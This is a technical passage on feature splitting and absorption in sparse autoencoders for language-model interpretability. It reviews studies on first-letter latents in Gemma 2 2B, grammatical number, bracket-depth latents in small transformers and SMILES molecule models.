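The L1 penalty could also explain the base64 case. If the model has one direction for base64 and another for digits in any context, a larger dictionary could combine them in one latent, as in the bracket example. That latent would still track a real distinction that affects the model's predictions, but "digit in base64" would not be a separate feature of the model. The evidence on base64 is consistent with both explanations.

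### Testing for a split with a k-sparse probe

A more exact test needs a property with a known value for every token. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, which is easy to label. Identifying it is not trivial for a language model, because the model receives each token as a single unit and has to learn from text that "dog" begins with D.

Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, far more than the bracket and molecule models in this reference. The study used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind published for the model. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word. The researchers recorded the activation at that word, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the words, and tested the probes on the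 rest.

They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases on which it fires:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For most letters, one or two latents aligned with the probe far better than the rest, but no SAE's best latents matched the probes' F1. In SAEs with low L0, the letter latents were precise but missed many words, while those in SAEs with high L0 detected more words but also fired on wrong ones. The best L0 varied by letter.

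The k-sparse probe shows whether several latents share a letter:

1. Train a linear probe on all the SAE's latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, starting with $k=1$.
3. Train an ordinary probe on those latents alone and measure its F1 on the held-out words.
4. Increase $k$ by one and repeat, up to 15. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count the added latent as part of a split.

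In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the model's first layer, F1 for the letter L rose by around 0.08 between $k=1$ and $k=2$, and by less than 0.01 at each later step. One of the two latents fired on lowercase l and the other on capital L. The curve for N was nearly flat from $k=1$, so one latent identified N about as well as several. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, such splits were more common at lower L0.

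Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at curves like these, and report that anything from 0.01 to 0.05 works well. If the latents never fire on a wrong letter and together cover a share $r$ of the correct words, then $F_1 = 2r/(1+r)$. With $r=0.94$ this is 0.97, so an extra latent that covers the missing 6 percent only just reaches the threshold. A latent for a single word falls far below it. If the SAE divided a letter evenly among a hundred latents, each would add less than 0.02, and the test would detect no split. In a bracket model, the test could likewise miss a latent for a depth that makes up only a few percent of brackets.

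The test also uses only one dictionary, which has 16,000 latents. It shows that two of these latents share the letter L, but not that a smaller dictionary had one latent for both cases. Showing that would require the same test on dictionaries of different sizes.

### Measuring absorption

The k-sparse test misses cases like this one for the letter S. In an SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responded to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

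To find out which latent supplied the letter, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent in turn by setting its activation to zero. They measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that only the ablated latent could change the output. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect smaller than 0.5. They then removed the part of the "short" latent that pointed along the S probe and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, so the removed part had supplied the letter.

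The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. This is the same kind of fusion as in the bracket example. Decoder similarity alone would not reveal it, because the letter is only a small component of a strong latent for the word.

The measurement for a whole dictionary repeats this check on many words:

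1. Find a letter's main latents with the k-sparse probe, including any split latents.
2. Collect the words that the ordinary linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
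5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

This measure undercounts absorption. It ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly and words whose first letter is represented by several other latents together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect. Such a strict measure is reasonable for showing that absorption exists, but its rates are a poor estimate of how much there is.

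The absorption rate was higher in the wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern by layer. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and the letter latents in the smaller dictionaries were also better classifiers. Increasing L0 reduces absorption but makes the letter latents less precise, so neither setting removes the problem.

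The result for width agrees with the bracket example, but it comes from only two sizes. A dictionary of 16,000 latents is already large enough to contain a latent for "short", so these results provide little evidence about the sizes at which absorption begins.

### Rates in smaller models and later SAEs

To test whether absorption was specific to Gemma, Chanin and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption occurred in all of them. It also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE trained on toy data with 12 known features, so absorption does not require an L1 penalty. The L1 runs all used the same training settings, so they show that absorption occurs in these smaller models but not that it grows with dictionary size.

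Later work has made the measure less strict. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing ablation with the share of the probe direction that a latent supplies. In the notation used earlier, with $p$ for the probe direction, latent $i$ supplies

$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}.$$

This needs no prompt that elicits the letter and works at any layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the information the latent supplies. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the absorption measure to cover all layers, partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents. It applied the measure to SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Differences between SAE designs were clearest at the largest size. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together, had the best absorption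 scores.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how often SAEs trained on GPT-2 show full absorption, in which all of a letter's main latents fall below a threshold while another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter. The best SAE with ordinary single-direction latents had a full absorption rate of 21.4 percent. The paper's own method, which arranges latents in groups of six that switch on and off together, had a rate of 8.7 percent but slightly worse reconstruction.

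Full absorption can be a small part of total absorption. For an SAE on the larger Mistral 7B, the same paper reports a full absorption rate of 17.0 percent but a score of 66.1 percent on a measure that includes partial absorption. Two studies that report an "absorption rate" may therefore be measuring different things, and their figures shouldn't be compared without checking how each defines the term.

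In contrast, *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) reports little absorption or splitting in a modified SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the absorption score rose with width but stayed very low, at 0.0139 with 6,000 latents and 0.0167 with 16,000. In longer training runs with 16,000 latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, the average number of latents per letter stayed close to one. A count near one could also come from a letter broken into pieces too small for the k-sparse test to detect, but absorption should then have been high, and it was not. Heavy splitting and absorption are therefore not inevitable at these sizes, but because the SAE was modified, the result doesn't show that an ordinary one would behave the same way.

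### Grammatical number: one latent or several

Grammatical number, whether a noun is singular or plural, is closer to syntax than a word's first letter is, because it determines the form of a verb that may come many words later. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) looked for the latents that encode grammatical number in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 512-dimensional activations, and then in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

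They trained Matryoshka SAEs on each model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the number of one noun, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". For each latent, they replaced its value in the plural prompt with its value from the singular one, and measured how much of the difference in the model's preference for singular verbs this removed. They used 367 verbs to avoid mistaking a latent specific to "is" and "are" for one that represents grammatical number. They kept latents that removed more than 20 percent of the difference.

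The table gives their results for prompts like "The dogs that the cat sees", where the next verb has to agree with "dogs".

| Model | Dictionary size | Plural latents found | Largest effect | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In Pythia-70M, several latents of similar strength represented the plural. Each larger model had one dominant latent, which was the strongest in all three sentence types tested, and one or two weaker latents that appeared in only some of those types.

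Several of the Pythia latents covered different types of noun. One responded most to people and organisations, another to physical objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third to words about art, religion and learning. These look like the fused latents in the bracket example, except that they combine "plural" with a type of noun rather than "opening bracket" with a depth. The effect sizes support this. If the eight latents carried separate shares of the plural, their effects should add up to about 1, but they add up to 3.6. Either their directions share a large plural component, or the model's response is far from additive.

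Solinsky and Pakhomov also found near-duplicates. Two plural-noun latents in Pythia's first MLP layer had almost the same effects on every later latent, and two latents that promoted plural verbs always fired together. They suspect that the SAEs had split single features for no good reason. By contrast, the letter and digit latents in the base64 case differed in both what activated them and what they predicted.

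Of all the embedding latents that passed the threshold in the three models, only one, in Llama, fired more on singular nouns than on plural ones. Singular seems to be the default in these models, with latents marking only the plural, so a property with two values may not have a latent for each.

Researchers can also misidentify the latent that carries a property if they rely on interventions alone. One latent in Pythia's fifth layer strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers increased its activation at the end of a prompt. In unmodified sentences, however, its activation depended on the noun inside the relative clause instead of the subject that the verb had to agree with. The researchers therefore also required a latent's ordinary activations to differ between singular and plural prompts.

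The larger models had larger dictionaries but fewer plural latents. Because the models differ as well as the dictionaries, this comparison can't show whether splitting increases with dictionary size. Relative to embedding dimension, Pythia's dictionary was the largest, with an expansion factor of 16 compared with about 7 for Gemma and 8 for Llama. Pythia's eight plural latents could come from the small model storing grammatical number in a more fragmented way, or from its relatively large dictionary splitting number into more latents. Training SAEs of several sizes on Pythia's embeddings and counting the plural latents in each would help to separate the two explanations.

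## Models trained on brackets and grammars: depth latents

Menon and colleagues used SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents to look for structural latents in small models trained on artificial languages. They did not track any latent from one dictionary size to the next, so their results show which latents such models can yield but very little about how latents split as the dictionary grows.

The experiments used three languages, with a separate model trained on each. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket and no limit on nesting depth. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, built from ten digits and operators that take one, two or three operands. English is a toy grammar of subject-verb-object sentences, with six parts of speech and ten words for each. The SAEs take as input the activations between each model's two blocks.

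### Latents for depth, counts and parts of speech

Menon and colleagues considered only SAEs whose reconstructions let the model keep producing valid strings. They inspected the latents by hand, wrote a rule for each promising one, and calculated the correlation between the rule and the latent's activation.

| Language | Rule | Latents in SAE | Sparsity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Depth 11 or more | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.924 |
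| Dyck-2 | All brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening and all closing brackets at depth 1 | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.912 |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack for the first kind of bracket | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.925 |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack for the second kind | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.814 |
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 256 | k = 16 | 0.972 |
| Expr | Last token | 1,024 | L1 | 0.984 |
| English | Adverbs | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.999 |
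| English | Adjectives | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.985 |
| English | Verbs | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunctions | 1,024 | k = 128 | 0.932 |

Depth here is the number of unclosed brackets before a token, so an outermost opening bracket has depth 0, not 1 as in the earlier examples.

The clearest depth latent acts as a threshold, firing at depth 11 or more in data with a mean depth of 8.3. As the worked example showed, this could happen because the model stores depth along a line or because the SAE has merged the rarer depths.

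A latent with a correlation of 0.924 can also miss some of the brackets it should detect. Suppose a quarter of all brackets lie at depth 11 or more, and an on-off latent fires only on those. It could miss about 11 percent of them and still have a correlation of 0.92. If those misses all fell at one depth, that would be absorption, and the correlation would not show it.

The Dyck-2 latent for depths 0 and 1 also depends on whether a bracket opens or closes, much like the fused latents in the worked example. Menon and colleagues also found latents that pair up matching brackets, mostly at low depths. Each takes values in a few narrow ranges, and its value at an opening bracket determines its value at the matching closing bracket. The two values together determine the depth, so the strength of a single latent carries information about several depths.

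In Expr, the counterpart of depth is the number of expressions still needed to complete the string. The count starts at 1. An operator with $n$ operands adds $n-1$, and a digit subtracts 1:

```
token    bin  un   4   tern  7   2   9
needed    2    2   1    3    2   1   0
```

The Expr latent fires when the count is exactly 1, here at the 4 and the 2. Menon and colleagues regard it as strong evidence that the model keeps a count, because finding these tokens without counting takes a much more convoluted procedure. It is weaker evidence that the latent is specific to one value. The count reaches 0 only at the last token, so a latent for "one or fewer" would fire on almost the same tokens. None of the latents in the table fires only at a value in the middle of the count's range.

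Eight of the ten come from SAEs with $k = 128$, equal to the activation dimension. In a dictionary of 1,024, the average latent can then fire on up to one token in eight, so the sparsity pressure that favours fused latents is weak. A sparser dictionary of the same size might divide depth differently.

### Sensitivity to training choices

Normalisation mattered as much for Expr and English as it did for Dyck-2. With TopK SAEs and no normalisation, the Expr model generated valid strings from reconstructed activations 99.88 percent of the time, and the English model did so 92.46 percent of the time. Normalising both the inputs and the reconstructions cut these figures to 0 and 0.37 percent. L1 SAEs did worse in most settings, with a best average of 33.31 percent on Expr and 1.13 percent on English.

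These averages cover every dictionary size and sparsity setting, so they can't show whether larger dictionaries helped. The average of about 50 percent on Dyck-2 could mean that every SAE worked partially, or that half worked perfectly and the rest failed. The only result Menon and colleagues report by dictionary size is that, after a fixed amount of training, the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs fell as a power law in the number of latents. The error would fall the same way whether the extra latents split depth or did something else.

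They also conclude that L1 SAEs consistently fail to produce interpretable latents, but their list contains an exception, the latent for the last token of an expression.

### Clamping a latent

To test whether the models use these latents, Menon and colleagues clamped them. They fixed one latent's activation at a chosen value on every token, decoded the result and let the model continue from there.

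Menon and colleagues gave the Expr model four incomplete expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. They clamped the counting latent to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum. If the model relied on this latent, a high value should have made it stop after one expression. Instead it generated exactly the number required every time. Clamping the English adjective latent at eleven values had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on grammaticality, and clamping the latents for other parts of speech gave the same result. They did not report clamping the Dyck-2 depth latent.

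Splitting could partly explain these results, because if several latents share the information about adjectives, setting one to zero leaves the others in place. It does not explain why raising a latent to its maximum on every token changed nothing. Either later layers do not use the latent's direction, or its maximum is small compared with the rest of the activation. For Expr, the sample of four prompts is also small.

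Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards latents with predictable effects. Let $l_1$ be the list of latent activations for one token, $l_2$ the nearest such list in the same string, and $g$ the decoder followed by the rest of the model. The added term is the mean squared difference between

$$g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2),$$

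with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Blending the latents of two tokens should therefore blend the model's predictions. With this term, the SAEs learned several latents for each of three parts of speech, and clamping groups of them worked. The adjective latents made nouns more likely, as they should, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. Once the mix of words shifted noticeably, however, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply.

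The new term produced no interpretable latents for Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues attribute this to attention, which is far from linear, while the term favours latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. What may follow an adjective doesn't depend on earlier words, so the MLP can handle it alone. When the researchers clamped an adjective latent but passed on only the resulting change in the MLP's output, the predictions were almost the same as under the full intervention. Bracket matching does depend on earlier tokens, so if a model uses depth, it most likely does so in its attention.

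### What probes decode and what the model uses

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) examined attention directly, using probes instead of SAEs. The main language was Dyck-(20,10), which has twenty kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The models had two layers, one attention head per layer and 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. When the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back, the models predicted the right closing bracket 98.2 to 100 percent of the time.

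The study compares depth, distance and the top of the stack. Distance is the number of steps between two tokens in the tree formed by the nesting. The top of the stack is the most recent unclosed bracket, whose kind determines which closing bracket is allowed. The table gives results for 64-dimensional models. The depth and attention interventions use harder languages, with more kinds of bracket or greater depth.

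| Quantity | Probe result | Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation 0.67 | Remove the probe's direction | 0 | Not given separately |
| Distance | Correlation 0.35 | Remove two probe directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Top of stack | Accuracy 1.000 | Block attention to that bracket | −0.967 | −0.014 |

The contrast between the interventions is striking, but the probes did not decode all three signals well, although the paper describes them all as strongly decodable. The distance probe had an $R^2$ of −0.17, worse than always guessing the average. Depth is a better example of a signal that can be decoded but seems to go unused.

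The intervention can't support such a broad conclusion even for depth. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the final block. By then the second layer's attention has already retrieved the matching bracket, so removing a direction there can affect only the output layer. They also measured accuracy only on the choice of closing bracket, which depends on the type of the last unclosed bracket and not on how many others are open.

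Sharma and colleagues report an experiment in their appendix that suggests the opposite. They removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens to read. Removing 8 dimensions lowered the share of attention on the correct bracket by 0.778, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.890. They report no random control for this test, and removing any 32 of the 64 dimensions would probably damage attention. Still, they conclude that attention probably uses the decoded geometry. Most plausibly, the model uses depth to find the bracket and then no longer needs it.

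This also helps reconcile their result with Singh's, described earlier, in which removing a depth direction from the final activations ruined the model's output. Singh studied counter languages, in which the number of open brackets of each kind determines which tokens may come next, so the output layer needs those counts. In Dyck-(20,10), the output layer mainly needs the kind of one bracket.

### Why matching brackets takes more than a straight line

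Yao and colleagues' construction, introduced earlier, finds the last unclosed bracket by looking for the most recent one at the current depth. Trained models can resemble this construction. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models with 32 dimensions on Dyck-(20,10). The first layer's attention was broad, as expected for counting brackets, and the second layer's queries and keys were arranged by depth when plotted.

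Matching by depth restricts how a model can store it. Attention scores an earlier token by the dot product of the current token's query $q$ with that token's key, which is a linear function $W_K x$ of its activation. If activations lie on a straight line, $x = u + d\,w$, then the score is

$$q \cdot W_K u + d\,(q \cdot W_K w).$$

For any given query, this can only rise or fall steadily with $d$, so it is highest at the deepest or the shallowest bracket and never at depth 3 alone. A curve removes the problem. With key $(d', d'^2)$ and query $(2d, -1)$, the score is

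$$2dd' - d'^2 = d^2 - (d-d')^2,$$

which peaks where the two depths are equal. Giving each depth its own direction works too. Information about position could do some of this work in a real model, but a model that matches purely by depth can't store it on a straight line at the input to the second layer. That is where Menon and colleagues trained their SAEs, and curves and separate directions are the geometries in which a larger dictionary has most reason to keep splitting depth.

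A model doesn't have to match brackets by depth. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can predict brackets optimally with attention that shows no trace of a stack. Attention can even be uniform, as long as the contributions of each matched pair cancel out. In their experiments, transformers with at least 97 percent accuracy typically did not develop the stack-like pattern. Most of Sharma and colleagues' models did develop it, but one trained from a different random seed relied on attention in its first layer instead. Depth latents from one bracket model may therefore not carry over to another that does the task equally well.

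Friedman and colleagues also found that a simplified description of a model can fit familiar strings but fail on new ones. When they projected the queries and keys onto four dimensions, the model made nearly the same predictions as before on strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training. Its predictions often changed on new structures, which the original model handled almost perfectly. The same kind of gap appeared when they replaced each query and key with the centre of its cluster, a method that resembles the one-latent-per-token SAE in the worked example, and when they tested on deeper strings. An SAE trained on brackets up to depth 10 could likewise reconstruct them well but describe the model poorly at depth 12.

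### Which depth latents an SAE can learn

The type of SAE also affects whether a depth-specific latent appears. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out where a single latent can fire in each type, and therefore what assumptions about the activations are built into that type.

| SAE | Where one latent can fire | Properties it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
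| TopK | In cone-like regions that meet at a point | Those that differ in direction, if all need a similar number of latents |
| SpaDE | Around a learned point | Those that lie some distance apart |

JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. SpaDE is the paper's own design. It stores a point $w_i$ for each latent and scores an activation $x$ by its distance from that point:

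$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \|x - w_i\|^2\big)$$

Sparsemax converts the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero.

On artificial clusters of points in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU latents never exceeded an F1 of about 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, while SpaDE reached 1. Hindupur and colleagues did not test brackets, but the same limit applies to depths on a straight line, where, as described earlier, a ReLU SAE can return only thresholds. SpaDE could return one latent per depth from the same model.

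Their formal-language experiment used the English grammar from Menon and colleagues, again with a two-layer model and 128-dimensional activations. All the SAEs had 256 latents, so the experiment compares SAE types and sparsity levels but not dictionary sizes. The best SpaDE latents identified parts of speech with an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and the best sparsity level differed between parts of speech. TopK SAEs needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring its reconstruction error below 5 percent of its variance, because some parts of speech vary along more dimensions than others.

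If anything, the comparison favored the older designs. Hindupur and colleagues reported the best results from a range of settings for those SAEs, but for SpaDE they reused a sparsity setting that had worked on the artificial clusters.

SpaDE also separated words of the same part of speech by their position in the sentence, more than the other SAEs did. This looks like splitting in a dictionary of fixed size. It could reflect a real distinction in the grammar, where a subject noun is followed by a verb or a conjunction, while an object noun can end the sentence. A latent for object nouns would therefore predict something that a general noun latent could not. Hindupur and colleagues do not report whether the SpaDE latents divide nouns into subjects and objects.

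They also plot the share of dead latents for each part of speech, but a high share may mean that the latents are specialised rather than unused. A latent counts as dead for nouns if it never fires on a noun, even if it fires on every verb. If 256 latents were divided equally among six parts of speech, and each latent fired only on its own part of speech, five sixths of the dictionary would count as dead for each part of speech.

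### An experiment that would show depth splitting

No published study appears to have shown one depth latent in a small dictionary becoming separate latents for depths 1, 2 and 3 in a larger one. The existing models are small enough to make the experiment cheap:

1. Train several two-layer models on Dyck-(20,10) from different seeds and record the activations between the layers. Use the average activation at each depth to check the geometry, as described earlier.
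2. Train L1 and TopK SAEs on those activations with 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 latents, using several seeds at each size. Keep L0 roughly constant and well below the dimension of the activations.
3. For each latent, tabulate how often it fires at each depth, separately for opening and closing brackets and at comparable positions in the string.

If a latent for depths 1 to 3 has split into three, the new latents should together cover the tokens it fired on, and each should have a high F1 for a single depth.

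Retraining the SAEs on activations resampled so that every depth is equally common would show how much the grouping depends on frequency. The model stays the same, so any change must come from the SAE. If each depth has its own direction, a latent shared by several depths should combine them arbitrarily, perhaps 2 with 7, and the combinations should vary between seeds. If the depths lie along a line or a gentle curve, the latent should still combine neighbouring depths.

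An intervention could then test whether the model uses the new latents. At a token where the depth is 3, the researcher would turn off the depth-3 latent and turn on the depth-2 latent at its usual strength. If the second layer matches brackets by depth, its attention should move to the enclosing bracket at depth 2, and the model should predict a closing bracket of the same kind. With twenty kinds of bracket, the model would seldom make this prediction by chance. In a small dictionary with one graded latent for depth, lowering that latent from its usual depth-3 value to its usual depth-2 value should have the same effect.

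## Models trained on molecules: atom and fragment latents

SMILES strings contain brackets too, so a model that generates molecules has to match them as well as get the chemistry right. Varadi and colleagues provide the most detailed data on dictionary size in such a model. They trained a six-layer transformer with 25 million parameters to write the SMILES strings of drug-like molecules one token at a time, then trained L1 SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on the output of each layer.

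Their model closes branches much as the bracket models close brackets. One attention head puts 49 percent of its attention on the matching opening parenthesis. When the researchers removed this head, 63.7 percent of generated molecules were valid, compared with about 90 percent when they removed a random head. Their SAE analysis covers atoms and groups of atoms, but not branch depth.

The SAEs are accurate enough to be worth interpreting. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, at least 97.7 percent of generated molecules were still valid for every layer and dictionary size. L1 SAEs failed almost completely on Menon and colleagues' bracket model, but that failure does not extend to small models in general.

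### How many latents a larger dictionary keeps

The table shows the percentage of latents from a smaller dictionary that Varadi and colleagues recovered in a larger one, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. Layers are numbered from 0. The last column shows the average best similarity between the smallest and largest dictionaries.

| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 2,048 to 8,192 | Average similarity, 2,048 to 8,192 |
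|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3 | 22.7 | 46.6 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 0.923 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 74.2 | 49.2 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 38.4 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 45.1 | 60.7 | 27.3 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 35.1 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 0.773 |

From layer 1 onwards, recovery falls with depth, but the average similarity stays far above the roughly 0.16 for random directions. Varadi and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with feature splitting, though they say deeper layers may also mix more unrelated properties together. They leave the question of whether splitting is common in molecular models to future work.

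The averages give a rough idea of what happened to the unrecovered latents. In layer 5, the recovered latents have similarities between 0.9 and 1, so the other 73.3 percent must average between about 0.69 and 0.73 for the overall average to be 0.773. In layer 3, the same calculation gives 0.77 to 0.83. A latent that splits evenly into two perpendicular ones has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so these figures are consistent with splitting. They are also consistent with a larger dictionary that divides the same tokens into slightly different categories that are no narrower.

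In every layer from 1 to 5, the second doubling preserved a higher percentage of latents than the first. If each doubling split latents at the same rate, the two percentages would be about equal. Perhaps most of the splitting happens at small sizes, or the last 4,096 latents mainly represent what the smaller dictionaries left out.

Two gaps in the experiment make the drop in recovery harder to interpret. The researchers adjusted the sparsity penalty to give an L0 between 10 and 50 but don't report the L0 of each SAE, so some of the differences between dictionaries may come from sparsity instead of size. They also didn't compare two dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds. If two such dictionaries shared only 40 percent of their latents, we could learn almost nothing about size from the 38.4 percent recovery rate in layer 3.

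The paper is also inconsistent about what it matched, because the appendix gives a formula for the similarity of decoder directions while the table's caption refers to activations. The random baseline suggests that the formula is right. Among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match to any given direction averages about 0.17, close to the reported baseline. Activations recorded over thousands of tokens would form vectors with many more dimensions, and the best match among random vectors of that size would be close to zero. If the table does compare decoder directions, it can't show whether a recovered latent fires on the same atoms as before, which is the problem the bracket example illustrated.

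The existing SAEs are enough for a direct check. One could tabulate each latent's activations at all three dictionary sizes against the number of bonds an atom can still form, which a linear probe recovered almost perfectly from this model. The table would show whether, for example, a latent for "two or more bonds left" is replaced at larger sizes by separate latents for two, three and four.

### The odd result in the first layer

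Varadi and colleagues describe the latents in early layers as stable, with an average similarity above 0.92. This is true of layer 1, but in layer 0 the average is between 0.41 and 0.63, the lowest of any layer.

In layer 0, roughly 940 latents have a match in every comparison, regardless of the sizes of the dictionaries. The counts are 948 (46.3 percent of 2,048), 954 (46.6 percent of 2,048), and 930 (22.7 percent of 4,096). In layer 1, by contrast, the number of matched latents rises from 1,624 in the first doubling to 3,359 in the second. The unmatched latents in layer 0 are very poor matches, averaging only 0.23 to 0.26 between the two larger dictionaries, not far above the random baseline.

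The simplest explanation is that layer 0 contains only about 940 directions worth representing, and that the remaining latents are dead or nearly dead. This would make sense for a model of SMILES, which has few kinds of token, because an activation after one layer probably depends mostly on the token itself and a few earlier ones.

The reconstruction results also support this explanation. In layer 1, quadrupling the dictionary halved the increase in the model's loss caused by using reconstructions, from 0.032 to 0.016. In layer 0, the increase grew from 0.031 to 0.042. Varadi and colleagues do not report how many latents were dead, so this explanation is still a guess. If it is correct, splitting did not cause the low recovery in layer 0, even though the recovery rate between the smallest and largest dictionaries is close to the one in layer 2, where splitting is a plausible explanation.

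### Rewriting the same molecule

One molecule can have several SMILES strings, such as `C1CCC(O)CC1` and `OC1CCCCC1` for cyclohexanol, and chemistry software chooses one as the standard, or canonical, form. This allows a test that has no close equivalent for brackets. A latent for a property of the molecule should fire on all of the molecule's strings, while a latent for a property of the string may fire on only some of them.

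Varadi and colleagues trained their model only on canonical strings. They then gave it other strings for the same molecules and measured the overlap between the two sets of active latents using Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active in both cases divided by the number active in at least one.

| Layer | 2,048 latents | 4,096 latents | 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.935 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
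| 1 | 0.677 | 0.818 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.605 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.383 | 0.579 |
| 4 | 0.606 | 0.379 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.595 | 0.327 | 0.220 |

If both strings activate the same number of latents, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of them, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. In layer 5, this fraction falls from 75 percent in the smallest dictionary to 36 percent in the largest.

Varadi and colleagues conclude that wider SAEs use more of their capacity for position-dependent representations and are therefore less stable under rewriting. The table supports this only for layers 4 and 5. In layers 0 to 2, the overlap rises with dictionary size, and in layer 3 it falls and then rises.

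In the same model, changing the dictionary size can reverse which layer is less sensitive to the order of the string. With 8,192 latents, layer 2 seems much less sensitive than layer 5, with an overlap of 0.844 compared with 0.220. With 2,048 latents, layer 5 is less sensitive, with an overlap of 0.595 compared with 0.461. A researcher with only one dictionary could therefore reach either conclusion about which layer represents the molecule and which represents the string, depending on the dictionary's size.

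Splitting would explain the fall in the later layers. The model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations at the O in `OC1CCCCC1` cannot depend on the ring that follows. At the O in `C1CCC(O)CC1`, the preceding tokens include four carbons, an open ring and the start of a branch. A broad latent for oxygen can fire in both places. If a larger dictionary replaces it with one latent for oxygen at the start of a string and another for oxygen in a branch, the two strings no longer share a latent for that atom. In the first layers, where context probably matters less, a larger dictionary might instead have a latent for each token or short pattern, which would fire wherever that token or pattern appeared.

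Varadi and colleagues describe the overlap as token-level, but don't explain how they paired the tokens of two strings that list the atoms in different orders and may contain different numbers of parentheses. The numbers therefore need some caution, and the unreported differences in L0 could also affect them.

Kenneth and colleagues avoided the pairing problem in their study of MolFormer by recording only each latent's highest activation in the string. They compared about 100,000 pairs of canonical and rewritten strings. MolFormer reads the whole string at once, so it can represent the oxygen in either version of cyclohexanol as part of the same molecule. Even so, rewriting a string generally changed the active latents more than corrupting it so that it no longer described a molecule, for example by deleting a ring digit.

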